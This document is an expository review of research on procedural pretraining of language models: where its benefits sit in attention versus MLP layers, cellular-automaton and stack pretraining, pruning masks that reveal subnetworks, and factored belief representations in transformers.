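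## Larger models: where the benefit sits after training on text and code

Procedural pretraining prepared the small transformers for exercises such as recall and addition. Jiang and colleagues also tested whether it prepares larger models for ordinary text and code, and whether the benefit again depends on which type of layer they copy. They mostly used GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each, a width of 768 and about 124 million parameters. Their largest model has 1.3 billion parameters.

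### A few million procedural tokens

Jiang and colleagues used two settings. In the additive setting, they kept the amount of target data fixed and added procedural tokens. In the substitutive setting, they cut the target data until the pretrained model just matched a baseline without procedural pretraining, which measures how much target data the procedural phase can replace. The usual score is perplexity, $e^L$, where $L$ is the next-token loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

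The researchers used two small corpora to choose the rules. UNION and SET helped on both WikiText (15 million tokens of encyclopedia text) and JavaCorpus (105 million tokens of code without documentation), while SORT helped only on WikiText. They then tested these three rules on three larger corpora. On each, 2.1 million procedural tokens, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the target data, were enough to beat the baseline clearly, and adding more did not always help. The table shows the results for the substitutive setting.

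| Corpus | Full target data | Procedural tokens | Share of the target data still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 655 million tokens | 2.1 million | 55% |
| CodeParrot (documented code) | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 67% |
| DeepMind-Math (maths problems in words) | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 86% |

The saving on DeepMind-Math took procedural tokens equal to about 0.6% of the target data, five times as many tokens as the other two savings. The 0.1% figure therefore doesn't apply to it, although the two appear close together in the paper's abstract.

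Small differences in loss can correspond to large savings in data, because the loss falls slowly late in training. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, pretraining on UNION lowered perplexity on C4 from 28.8 to 27.3, a difference of only 0.05 in the loss, but the model needed just 66% of the C4 data to match its baseline. On CodeParrot, its perplexity fell from 3.45 to 3.36, and it needed 75% of the data. The benefit persisted when model size and target data both increased tenfold, but the savings were smaller than in the 124-million-parameter model and required 82 million procedural tokens. The larger models' perplexities have no reported spread over seeds.

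### Attention for code, MLPs for prose

To locate the benefit, Jiang and colleagues again copied only the attention layers or only the MLPs into a new model. Every model here starts with random token embeddings, so the comparison is cleaner than in the small models, where full transfer also copied altered embeddings.

The best choice of which weights to transfer depended on the target data. On JavaCorpus, attention-only transfer gave the lowest perplexity and the most accurate code completion. On C4, MLP-only transfer was best, reducing the share of C4 that the model needed from 55% to 42%. It also gave the highest score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. On WikiText, MLP-only transfer beat attention-only transfer, though the researchers treat full transfer as the best setting there. Full transfer was also best on CodeParrot and DeepMind-Math,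 which mix natural language with code or mathematics.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that pretrained attention helps with structured data and pretrained MLPs help with natural language. They find the MLP result intriguing because many researchers believe that a language model's MLPs store facts, and sorting lists of arbitrary symbols teaches no facts.

The contrast between code and prose rests on a single corpus of pure code, and the training recipes also differed. The learning rate was $8 \times 10^{-5}$ for JavaCorpus and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for WikiText and C4, in both the procedural phase and the phase that followed. The procedural models for prose therefore trained at about six times the learning rate of those for pure code, which may have changed their MLPs differently. MLP-only transfer still performed best on C4 with a lower weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training),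 but a similar check of the learning rate would be more informative. The localisation results also come only from the 124-million-parameter model, so they don't show where the benefit sits at 1.3 billion parameters.

If different rules train different skills, a mixture of rules might do better than any single rule. Jiang and colleagues mixed SET and UNION in varying proportions, kept the total number of procedural tokens fixed, and started each sequence with a token that marked its rule. Many mixtures beat both pure SET and pure UNION, on JavaCorpus with attention-only transfer and on WikiText with full transfer. The researchers infer that the benefits of the two rules accumulate, but variety could also help by keeping the model from adapting too closely to one rule. Comparing the heads and weights that each rule relies on within a mixed model would help distinguish these explanations, but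 the researchers measured only perplexity.

### Neural cellular automata

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a different view of the MLPs in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. Their automata update every cell of a grid from its neighbours, as Rule 110 does, but the rule is a small neural network with random, untrained weights. The network takes a cell and its eight neighbours as input and outputs a probability for each of ten possible next states. Sampling at a very low temperature almost always picks the most likely state, so the automaton is nearly deterministic.

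To make one training sequence, the researchers draw a new random network, fill a 12 × 12 grid at random and let the automaton run. They cut each successive grid into 36 patches of 2 × 2 cells. A patch can take $10^4$ forms, and each form is one token. Many random networks produce dull sequences, such as grids that freeze after a few steps, so the researchers compress every sequence with the standard program gzip and calculate

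$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{compressed size}}{\text{original size}}.$$

They normally keep only sequences with $r$ above 50%. A low value means the sequence is very repetitive. A high value can mean either rich structure or near-chaos, because gzip mainly detects repeated strings and can't detect an underlying rule.

The best range of $r$ was above 50% for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 30 to 40% for CodeParrot. The corpora's own ratios differ in the same direction, at 60 to 70% for the web text and 32% for the code. Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the procedural data to that of the target data.

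Most of the experiments used a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained first on 164 million automaton tokens and then on ordinary data. After 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, its perplexity was 13.82, against 14.66 from a random start and 14.36 after a first phase on nested brackets. A first phase on the same number of tokens from C4 gave 14.69, no better than a random start. The automaton phase lowered perplexity from 8.11 to 7.70 on mathematical web pages and from 1.92 to 1.84 on CodeParrot, though brackets did almost as well on CodeParrot, at 1.85. A model with 3 billion parameters kept an advantage of about 6% through 98 billion tokens of educational web text.

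To locate the benefit, Lee and colleagues took the complete automaton-trained model, replaced some groups of weights with random ones, and then trained it on text or code. They treated the LayerNorm weights, the learned scale factors that a transformer applies to the residual stream before each layer, as a separate group. Re-initialising the attention weights hurt performance most on both OpenWebText and CodeParrot. Keeping the MLP and LayerNorm weights made perplexity worse on OpenWebText than re-initialising them, and made almost no difference on CodeParrot. They propose that attention learns general ways of tracking dependencies and inferring rules, while the MLPs store patterns specific to the automata.

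They also looked for heads that behave like induction heads. They fed the models random sequences, each followed by an exact copy, and measured how strongly each head attended from a repeated token to the token after its first occurrence. They then subtracted the head's attention to the same position when the second half was unrelated to the first. The automaton-trained models had 22 times as many heads above the threshold as the randomly initialised models.

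The threshold was the 99th percentile of the scores in random models, so 1% of random heads exceed it. The 1.6-billion-parameter model has 768 heads, of which about 8 exceed the threshold in a random model and about 170, or 22%, in a trained one. That is a real change, but the threshold is low because heads in a random network hardly match repeated tokens. The probe also tests only where a head attends, not whether it copies the tokens it attends to. And since the comparison is with untrained networks, it doesn't show that training on automata produces more such heads than training on text or brackets would.

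In a model with 400 million parameters, automaton pretraining lowered OpenWebText perplexity from 17.83 to 16.32. A control for the size of the weights, using random weights with the same simple statistics as the pretrained ones, lowered it only to 17.77, which is 4% of the gain. An initialisation that imitates attention patterns common in trained transformers lowered it to 17.81. Most of the benefit must therefore come from more specific structure in the weights.

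### Where the two studies conflict

Let $A$, $F$ and $N$ stand for pretrained attention, MLP and LayerNorm weights, and let $P$ be the final perplexity of a model that starts with the listed parts pretrained and everything else random. On C4, Jiang and colleagues found

$$P(F) < P(A, F) \quad \text{and} \quad P(F) < P(\text{random start}).$$

On OpenWebText, Lee and colleagues found

$$P(A) < P(A, F, N) < P(F, N).$$

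The two findings about MLPs could both be right. Jiang and colleagues show that pretrained MLPs help when the attention weights are random, while Lee and colleagues show that pretrained MLP and LayerNorm weights do harm when the attention weights are pretrained too. The findings seem to conflict partly because the baseline is a random start in the first study and a fully pretrained model in the second. Results from the small models had already shown that the effect of MLPs can depend on the attention layers they are combined with.

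The conflict about attention is harder to resolve. Re-initialising the attention weights of a pretrained model is the same operation as MLP-only transfer, apart from the LayerNorm weights. Jiang and colleagues found that this improved perplexity on C4, while Lee and colleagues found that it worsened perplexity on OpenWebText. Both corpora consist of English web pages, so the target language is unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

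One likely cause is the procedural data. SET, SORT and UNION each follow a fixed rule, so a model can store the procedure in its weights. Every automaton sequence follows a new rule, which the model has to infer from the first few grids and then apply to the rest. Inferring the rule requires comparing positions far apart in the sequence, which only attention can do. Automata may therefore train attention in ways that are useful for text, while sorting leaves attention patterns that text training first has to undo.

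The length of the first phase could also matter, since 164 million tokens is about 80 times 2.1 million. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that long procedural training can harm the MLPs. They trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on procedural data and then on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. After 500 steps of procedural training on nested brackets of 128 kinds, the prediction error was 7.7% lower than from a random start, but after 24,000 steps it was 13.3% higher. When the researchers copied only the attention weights, brackets still helped even after the longest procedural training. For brackets and REVERSE, attention-only transfer matched or beat full transfer, while MLP-only transfer lost most of the benefit.

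These results would fit the idea that Jiang and colleagues stopped training early enough for their MLPs to stay useful and Lee and colleagues did not. But in Friedemann and colleagues' experiments, the decline began as the model came close to solving the procedural task. It did not appear with cellular automata, the only task their model never solved. Long training may therefore make MLPs less useful only when the rule is simple enough for the model to master.

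The baselines probably did not train equally well. Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each method and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10% of training. Jiang and colleagues used no such warm-up on C4, so their baseline took full-sized steps from random weights. Procedural pretraining might therefore help partly by moving the weights to a point where large steps do less harm. The shuffled-weight test could check this, but it covered only the diagnostic tasks. Wu and colleagues had found that weight statistics alone gave 39% of the benefit of pretraining on ordinary text, so the MLPs' advantage on C4 could come partly from the scale of their weights.

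Results from images don't favour either attention or MLP layers. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, trained vision transformers on nested brackets for 1% of the training budget before training them on images. Accuracy on the ImageNet-1K benchmark rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, and the model could match the baseline with 28% fewer images. On a smaller set of images, accuracy was 68.5% from a random start and 72.0% with the pretrained weights. Shuffling the pretrained attention weights lowered the latter figure to 70.6%, and shuffling the MLP weights lowered it to 70.7%. The last four of the twelve blocks carried nearly all of the benefit.

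### An experiment that could decide

An experiment to resolve the conflict would use one architecture, one text corpus and two sources of procedural data, such as UNION and cellular automata. For each source, researchers would build all eight combinations of pretrained and random attention, MLP and LayerNorm weights, and train each with several seeds. The fully random combination would have its own tuned learning rate and a warm-up.

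If the procedural data explain the conflict, removing pretrained attention should help after UNION and hurt after automata. If the LayerNorm weights explain it, re-initialising only those weights should change the result. Varying the length of the procedural phase would test whether the MLPs are over-specialised, and adding shuffled MLP weights would show how much of the MLPs' benefit comes from the scale of their weights.

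Researchers would also need to measure perplexity at several points in training, because the ranking of first phases can reverse. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained 127-million-parameter models first on various corpora and then on English, replacing the embeddings in between. After 10 million words of the second phase, a first phase on other English text had lowered perplexity by up to 45%, and one on unnested brackets by 11%. After 300 million words, the best bracket model had 3% lower perplexity than the baseline, while the English model's lead had shrunk to 0.8%, which was within the noise. This may also explain why a first phase on C4 gave Lee and colleagues no benefit after billions of tokens.

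Fittschen and colleagues then located the early benefit of English much more precisely than by layer type. They copied small groups of components from the English-trained model into a randomly initialised one, and in a second test re-initialised the same components in the English-trained model. The table shows how much of the original gain remained after 30 million words of the second phase.

| Components | Copied into a random model | Re-initialised in the trained model |
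|---|---|---|
| First block only | 14% | 30% |
| Six selected heads only | 15% | 59% |
| First block and six selected heads | 79% | 6% |
| First block and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

Four of the six selected heads are induction heads. The other two are previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and record its identity, so that an induction head can find the position that follows a given token. All six depend on the first block. Its MLP adds nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads use this constant to attend by position alone. When the researchers set the MLP's output to zero, the attention of one of these heads to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, the head worked perfectly.

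This circuit is a module in a strong sense, since transferring it carries over most of the benefit and little remains without it. It includes both attention heads and the MLP that supports them, so transferring only attention or only MLPs would split it. Either result could mislead researchers who assume that a skill belongs to one type of layer.

The researchers also built the circuit by hand in a randomly initialized model, using measurements from the trained model but none of its weights. After training on 30 million words, perplexity was 70.5 starting from the hand-built circuit, 70.9 from the whole trained model and 88.4 from a random start. The benefit at that stage therefore comes from what the circuit does and requires no knowledge of English.

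The same method has not yet explained a benefit from procedural data. The model trained on unnested brackets formed no induction heads in its first phase, and the mechanism behind its more durable gain is unknown. Automata look like a better candidate for it, because the heads that Lee and colleagues counted can be copied and re-initialised in the same way to test whether they cause the benefit or only appear alongside it.

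### A stack before language

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can miss an improvement in one particular skill. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) reports such an improvement after pretraining on STACK, which consists of sequences of push and pop operations. Models with 135 and 360 million parameters trained first on STACK, then on educational web text, and finally on questions that take several steps to answer. The STACK phase added only about 1% more training tokens.

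On MuSiQue, a set of questions with two to four dependent steps, the smaller model's F1 score rose from 38.1 to 42.0. F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores also rose by 2.2 points on HotpotQA and 0.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, two similar benchmarks. The smaller model's language-modelling loss was about the same with and without STACK. The larger model's loss was slightly worse with STACK, but its scores on MuSiQue and HotpotQA rose.

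The gains were confined to questions with chained steps, where each step needs the answer to the one before. To name the birthplace of a film's director, for instance, a model must first identify the director. Questions that compare two independent facts, such as which of two films came out first, showed no consistent gain. Chaining also improved on an artificial task, in which models had to follow up to four links through a randomly ordered list of connected pairs. Models trained on STACK before text reached almost perfect accuracy, while those trained only on text failed on many of the four-link questions.

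Shinnick and colleagues then kept the same input sequences but replaced the stack with a queue, in which "pop" removes the oldest item instead of the newest. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", a stack contains A and C, while a queue contains B and C. Models trained on the queue did worse on the questions than models with no procedural training, although their language-modelling loss was similar. In another variant, the model tracked a stack but had to output its contents in random order. This preserved much of the benefit, so keeping track of which items remain seems to matter most. It is unclear why training on a queue, which also requires tracking, does harm.

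The researchers also varied the timing of the STACK phase, inserting it before the text, after 25, 50 or 75% of the text, or after all of it. It helped most at the start, less in the middle and not at all at the end. The table shows F1 scores for the start and the end, with two of the three learning rates tried at the end.

| STACK phase | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
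| Before the text | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| After the text, learning rate 0.004 | 23.6 | 25.1 | 45.0 |
| After the text, learning rate 0.0004 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

The advantage of starting with STACK persisted at every point the researchers checked during 2.7 billion tokens of text, which they take as evidence that the early phase influences the whole course of training. It is less clear why late training failed. The higher learning rate clearly damaged what the model had learned from text, and the lower one may have changed the model too little to teach it anything. STACK also used the same vocabulary as the text, so late training used words with established meanings as interchangeable symbols. Training on STACK with a separate set of tokens would show whether the order itself matters or whether late training failed because it disrupted the word embeddings.

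Shinnick and colleagues state that they do not explain how STACK changes the model's parameters. They copied the whole network, including the embeddings, from one phase to the next, so their results don't show whether the gain comes from attention or the MLPs. Shuffling the STACK-trained weights removed much of the benefit on the artificial task, which indicates that the weights' arrangement matters but doesn't identify which part of it does. The stack and queue models would be worth comparing more closely, since they read identical inputs and differ only in which item each "pop" removes.

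## Subnetworks found by pruning: from brackets to English

Unlike copying all the attention layers, pruning can in principle show which heads a skill depends on, because learned masks like those of Csordás and colleagues can switch off whole heads as well as single weights. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used this method to test whether the heads a model needs for brackets still matter after it has learned English.

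### How to learn a mask

A model with 144 heads has $2^{144}$ possible subsets of heads, far too many to try. Researchers therefore attach an adjustable gate $z_i$ to each head and let gradient descent choose. If $h_i$ is the output of head $i$ and $\bar h_i$ is its average output over many examples, the gated head contributes

$$\tilde h_i = z_i h_i + (1 - z_i)\,\bar h_i.$$

A fully open gate ($z_i = 1$) leaves the head unchanged, and a closed gate replaces the head's output with its average. Using the average instead of zero matters because later layers may rely on the constant part of what a component writes, as the previous-token heads did in the English-trained model of Fittschen and colleagues.

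The model's weights stay frozen while the gates train. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(z) + \lambda \sum_i P(z_i > 0),$$

where the sum is the expected number of open gates. A head stays open only if closing it would raise the task loss by more than $\lambda$.

A gate that is simply on or off gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The usual solution is to draw each gate at random at every step. With $u$ uniform between 0 and 1 and $\sigma$ the logistic function,

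$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha_i\Big)\right), \qquad z_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s_i - 0.1)\big).$$

Stretching and clipping often make $z_i$ exactly 0 or 1, but the probability of each outcome changes smoothly with $\alpha_i$, which training can adjust. Hu and colleagues adopted their method from *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024). The method sets a target for the share of closed gates and adjusts the penalty during training until the model reaches it. It then rounds every gate to 0 or 1, which gives a mask, a fixed list of heads to keep.

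### A bracket mask applied to English

Hu and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, which has twelve blocks of twelve attention heads, for 500 steps (33 million tokens) on k-Shuffle Dyck, the language of unnested brackets, with 64 kinds of bracket. They then learned a mask that kept half of the heads. Before applying the mask, they trained the model with all its heads for 10,000 steps on web text from C4, so English had no influence on which heads the mask kept.

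The masked model, which keeps only the 72 heads that handle brackets, did significantly better on English than models with 72 random heads ($p \ll 0.001$), both in its loss on C4 and on the grammar test BLiMP. This suggests that the bracket heads matter more for English than other heads do. The complementary mask, which keeps the other 72 heads, did poorly, but this adds little independent evidence, because a random mask includes about 36 of the bracket heads and the complement includes none. The masked model also did worse than the full network, so heads outside the mask contribute to English too.

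Hu and colleagues suggest that the subnetwork mostly handles syntax. When they applied the mask, accuracy on BLiMP's morphology questions, which test the forms of words, fell much more than accuracy on syntax and semantics. But losing any 72 heads might lower accuracy on morphology more. A double dissociation would also require the reverse pattern in the complement, with syntax falling more than morphology. The bracket phase also improved morphology, which the researchers call a second-order effect.

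The table shows the full model's results after different first phases. Retrieval is the loss on passages that repeat a list of nouns, and lower is better.

| First phase | Loss on C4 | BLiMP accuracy | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| Other C4 text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| Unnested brackets, 64 kinds | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| Nested brackets, 64 kinds | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
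| Nested brackets, one kind | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| Copying | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 |

The gain in grammar is less than one point, with a reported spread of 0.7 points for unnested brackets and 1.1 for the baseline. The gain in retrieval is much clearer, at 0.096, with spreads of 0.012 and 0.003. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found the same in larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters. A bracket phase still helped, saving at least 21 billion tokens at 3 billion parameters. Scores on general benchmarks did not consistently follow grammar scores, and they improved only when the first phase had improved long-range retrieval. So if the bracket heads do carry something over to English, it is more likely to be retrieval than syntax.

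In the table, an extra phase of ordinary English also improved loss, by two-thirds as much as the brackets did. This phase raised the learning rate from near zero a second time, so it was not quite the same as longer training. The restart may explain part of the benefit in this small model. It seems less important at larger scale, where Yamaguchi and colleagues found that an extra text phase changed the average benchmark score by only −0.2 to +0.4 points.

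To test whether the bracket rule matters, Hu and colleagues generated three imitations of the bracket data, based on the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples. The triple-based imitation has realistic short runs of symbols, but its brackets don't always have to close. All three imitations helped less than real brackets. The triple-based one helped most and the single-symbol one least. Short-range statistics therefore explain at most part of the benefit, and the long-range rule adds to it.

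The benefit also appeared in a model with 1 billion parameters, which needed 33% fewer tokens to match its baseline (1.10 billion, including the brackets, instead of 1.63 billion). But *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which tested training on brackets before English and five other European languages, reports in its title that the method "doesn't always help". Hu and colleagues' pruning result comes from the smaller model and from English only.

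### Reused or merely well trained?

Hu and colleagues conclude that the model reuses the bracket subnetwork for English. Their comparison supports only the weaker claim that heads important for brackets tend to be important for English too. Training on brackets might leave some heads with larger or better-organised weights than the rest. English training could then build on those heads because they already influence the output, but give them entirely new functions. The bracket mask would still beat random masks in that case.

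The distribution of heads across layers could also explain part of the result. Hu and colleagues gave the random masks as many heads as the bracket mask, but they don't mention matching the number in each layer. If the bracket mask keeps more heads in layers that any language model needs, it would have an advantage unrelated to brackets. Random masks with the same number of heads per layer as the bracket mask would test this.

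To show reuse, researchers would have to follow individual heads through both phases, identifying what a head does on brackets, checking that it does the same thing after English training, and showing that performance on English depends on that operation. Fittschen and colleagues did this for models whose first phase was English text, and included brackets as a comparison. They trained each model on English three times, varying the embeddings, tokenizer and data order, and scored how strongly each of the 144 heads behaved like an induction head or a previous-token head. The table shows how well the scores correlated between runs.

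| First phase | Induction heads | Previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Unnested brackets | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Without a first phase, induction heads formed in entirely different places in the three runs, even though the runs started from the same random weights. After a first phase on English, the induction heads shared by all three runs were exactly those that had formed in that phase. Together with the transfer of those heads into random models, this is good evidence that the heads are reused.

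Brackets gave a different result, although Fittschen and colleagues generated them with the same settings as Hu and colleagues. The bracket phase produced no induction heads, so later runs formed them in 19 different places. Those runs inherited only one previous-token head. Induction is therefore probably not why the heads in Hu and colleagues' mask matter for English, and their actual function is unknown.

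Counting is one possibility. To predict unnested brackets, a model has to track how many of each kind are open, and a head can estimate the count for one kind by spreading its attention over all earlier brackets of that kind. Researchers could look for such heads after the bracket phase and test whether the same heads still compare counts after English training. They could also shuffle the weights within each head of the mask before English training, to test whether the heads matter only because of the size of their weights. This explanation deserves a direct test because Fittschen and colleagues cite a study in which the gains from a first phase disappeared when the baseline started from better-chosen random weights.

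### Two rules in one network

A mask depends on the data used to learn it. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) shows how much, using small transformers trained to turn statements into questions. For "The cat that doesn't purr does sleep", English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary to the front and ask "Does the cat that doesn't purr sleep?" A simpler linear rule moves the first auxiliary, which here gives an ungrammatical question beginning with "Doesn't". In every question example in the training data, the main verb's auxiliary was also the first, so both rules fit.

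Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model with 48 heads and learned three masks from different data. They then tested the masked models on sentences where the rules conflict.

| Data used for pruning | Correct auxiliary where the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 30% |
| Training data | 23% |
| 100 sentences where the rules disagree | 100% |
| Training data, while raising the loss on those 100 sentences | 0% |

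The last subnetwork still scored 100% on sentences like those in training, and the researchers call its behaviour equivalent to the linear rule. The score doesn't quite establish this, because it counts only correct answers, and a wrong answer need not be the sentence's first auxiliary. But the second subnetwork is striking because it applies the hierarchical rule perfectly, while the full model usually fails to.

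Pruning could find both subnetworks early in training, the linear one after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000. At that point the full model scored only 5% on the sentences that distinguish the rules, so a network can contain a rule that its behaviour barely shows. Pruning could still find both subnetworks late in training, even as the full model came closer to the hierarchical rule.

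Two subnetworks can behave differently without being separate modules, because they can share heads. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, then pruned it twelve times to half its size, changing only the random seed. All twelve came within 3 points of the full model on ordinary test sentences, but they differed greatly on harder cases. On sentences like "If the bell rang, the dog barked", which doesn't imply that the dog barked, accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

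Nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, including twelve smaller ones that relied almost entirely on superficial cues. Four of the nine attended to words that occur in both sentences, which helps the model apply the crude rule that overlapping sentences imply each other. Removing three of the nine from the full model cut its accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects from 86.7% to 3.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 80.4%. The better rule, which handles these swaps, evidently depends on heads that the crude rule also uses, so removing the crude rule would remove the better one too.

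Hu and colleagues do not report how much their bracket mask varies with the pruning seed. The heads that recur across many seeds would be the best to examine for a shared operation.

### Subnetworks for subroutines

Researchers can also use pruning to look for the steps within a task. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to find the odd one out among four images or sentences, using rules with two parts. In one language task, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, while in the fourth either the subject or the verb was plural. A network that solves this in steps should determine the subject's number and the verb's number separately.

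For each step, Lepori and colleagues learned a mask over individual weights to isolate a subnetwork, then ran two tests. The subnetwork alone should perform its own step better than the other step, and the network without it should perform the other step better. Small BERT models generally passed both tests, and models already trained on ordinary text passed more reliably. The image networks gave mixed results. In one task, deciding whether shapes touched depended on a compact subnetwork, while checking their number seemed to be spread more widely across the network.

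In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) compared masks for ten string operations in a single transformer with 58 million parameters. The masks for "echo" (repeat the last symbol), "repeat" (write the string twice) and "swap" (exchange the ends) could all copy a string well, but the copy mask could not perform those three operations. The copy mask was also the smallest and lay largely inside the others. These results would be expected if the network used one copying routine for several operations. But shared activations may serve different functions in different tasks, and the masks for "reverse", "swap" and "shift" overlapped heavily even though none could perform the others' operations well.

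The researchers also combined the repeat and reverse masks. Neither could do echo alone, but their union reached 78%, which the researchers take as a sign of some modularity. A less interesting explanation is that the full network could already do echo, and keeping more of its activations gets closer to the full network. Adding as many random activations to the repeat mask as the reverse mask adds would distinguish the two explanations.

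### Does a mask reveal a subnetwork or create one?

Learning a mask is a kind of training, so it could produce behaviour that the network never had. Zhong and Andreas showed that a random transformer can perform recall when only its embeddings are trained, and a mask can similarly select useful parts from random weights. The risk grows with the number of gates. Ahuja and colleagues' 48 gates allow $2^{48}$ masks, while a mask over the weights of Lepori and colleagues' BERT models has 12.8 million gates, one for each weight. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned whole heads partly because masking individual weights can produce subnetworks that behave quite differently from the original model.

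Lepori and colleagues tested for this by learning masks on random networks. They found subnetworks that performed one step and not the other, so success on the subnetwork test alone proves little. Removing those subnetworks never caused the expected selective loss. In one type of image network, however, the trained networks' results did not differ significantly from the random networks' results for three of the six steps tested.

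This control is rather easy to pass. A random network can't do the whole task, so removing a subnetwork can't selectively damage an existing skill. Lepori and colleagues also tried 24 pruning settings for each trained network and step, and kept the one with the largest selective loss on validation data. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of running a separate search.

Ahuja and colleagues tested random networks, where pruning found neither rule. As a better control, they also trained a transformer on the same questions plus 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. Pruning then failed to find a linear subnetwork, even after a search over 128 settings. When the extra examples fit only the linear rule, pruning found no hierarchical subnetwork. These networks were fully trained and had the same number of heads, so if pruning simply created the rules, it should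 have worked on them too. This is strong evidence that the masks revealed rules the network had learned from ambiguous data.

Recent work has made such controls more important. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned masks find much smaller circuits than pruning by estimated importance. The method was tuned with a search of 256 pruning runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many methods, including causal ones, give plausible explanations of random networks, and argues for testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

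A model may contain more than one subnetwork for the same task. Bayat Makou (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but most of these worked for other words too. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the performance. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. Two different masks can therefore describe the same computation. Bhaskar and colleagues' subnetworks, by contrast, behaved alike on ordinary sentences but followed different rules. Comparing lists of heads can't distinguish these cases, but testing the subnetworks on inputs where the candidate rules predict different outputs can.

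Hu and colleagues' imitation data could serve as a similar control for the bracket mask. A model trained on the triple-based imitation gets as much training on the same symbols, but without the rule that every bracket must close. If a mask learned from that model predicted the important heads for English equally well, the bracket rule could not be the reason those heads matter.

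## Hidden processes kept in separate directions

Pruning assigns a skill to a set of heads, but a network can also pass two quantities through the same heads and keep them separate by storing them along different directions of the residual stream. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, looked for modules of this kind. They first worked out what the activations should look like if a network tracked each of five hidden processes separately, then trained small transformers on data from all five running side by side.

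### What the past reveals about the future

The simplest of these processes are hidden Markov models, which are always in one of a few states. At each step, the process moves to a new state or stays in the same one, and emits a token, all with fixed probabilities. Anyone who sees only the tokens has to infer the state.

Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, work through an example by hand. The process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three states can be called "zero", "one" and "random", after what they emit next. Before any tokens arrive, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, the process was either in "one", which always emits a 1, and has moved to "random", or in "random", which emits a 1 half the time, and has moved to "zero". The probabilities are now 2/3 for "random", 1/3 for "zero" and 0 for "one". If the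 second token is also a 1, it can't have come from "zero", so it came from "random", and the process is now in "zero". From then on, a predictor always knows which state the process is in.

This list of probabilities is the predictive vector, which contains everything in the past tokens that helps to predict the future ones. When a token $x$ arrives, the vector $\eta$ changes to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

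The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits $x$. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of $x$. Dividing by it makes the new entries sum to one.

The predictive vectors for all possible contexts form a shape called the belief geometry of the process. For the process above, it consists of seven points. For Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens, it is a fractal inside a triangle. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reported that a linear projection of a trained transformer's activations closely resembles this fractal.

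### Joint and factored encodings

Now let two processes, A and B, run at once, each with two states. Let $p$ be the probability that A is in its state 1 and $q$ the probability that B is in its state 1. If nothing links the two, the four combinations of states have the probabilities

$$\big(pq,\;\; p(1-q),\;\; (1-p)q,\;\; (1-p)(1-q)\big).$$

A joint encoding stores all four numbers in this list, which vary in 3 dimensions because they sum to one. A factored encoding stores only $p$ and $q$, along two perpendicular directions, so it needs 2 dimensions. The joint encoding also depends on only two quantities, but it needs a third dimension because its points lie on a curved surface that doesn't fit in a plane.

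For $N$ processes, or factors, whose predictive vectors have $d_1, \dots, d_N$ entries, the two encodings need

$$\text{joint: } \prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n - 1, \qquad\qquad \text{factored: } \sum_{n=1}^{N} (d_n - 1).$$

The difference soon becomes enormous. Twenty three-state processes would take about 3.5 billion dimensions in a joint encoding and 40 in a factored one.

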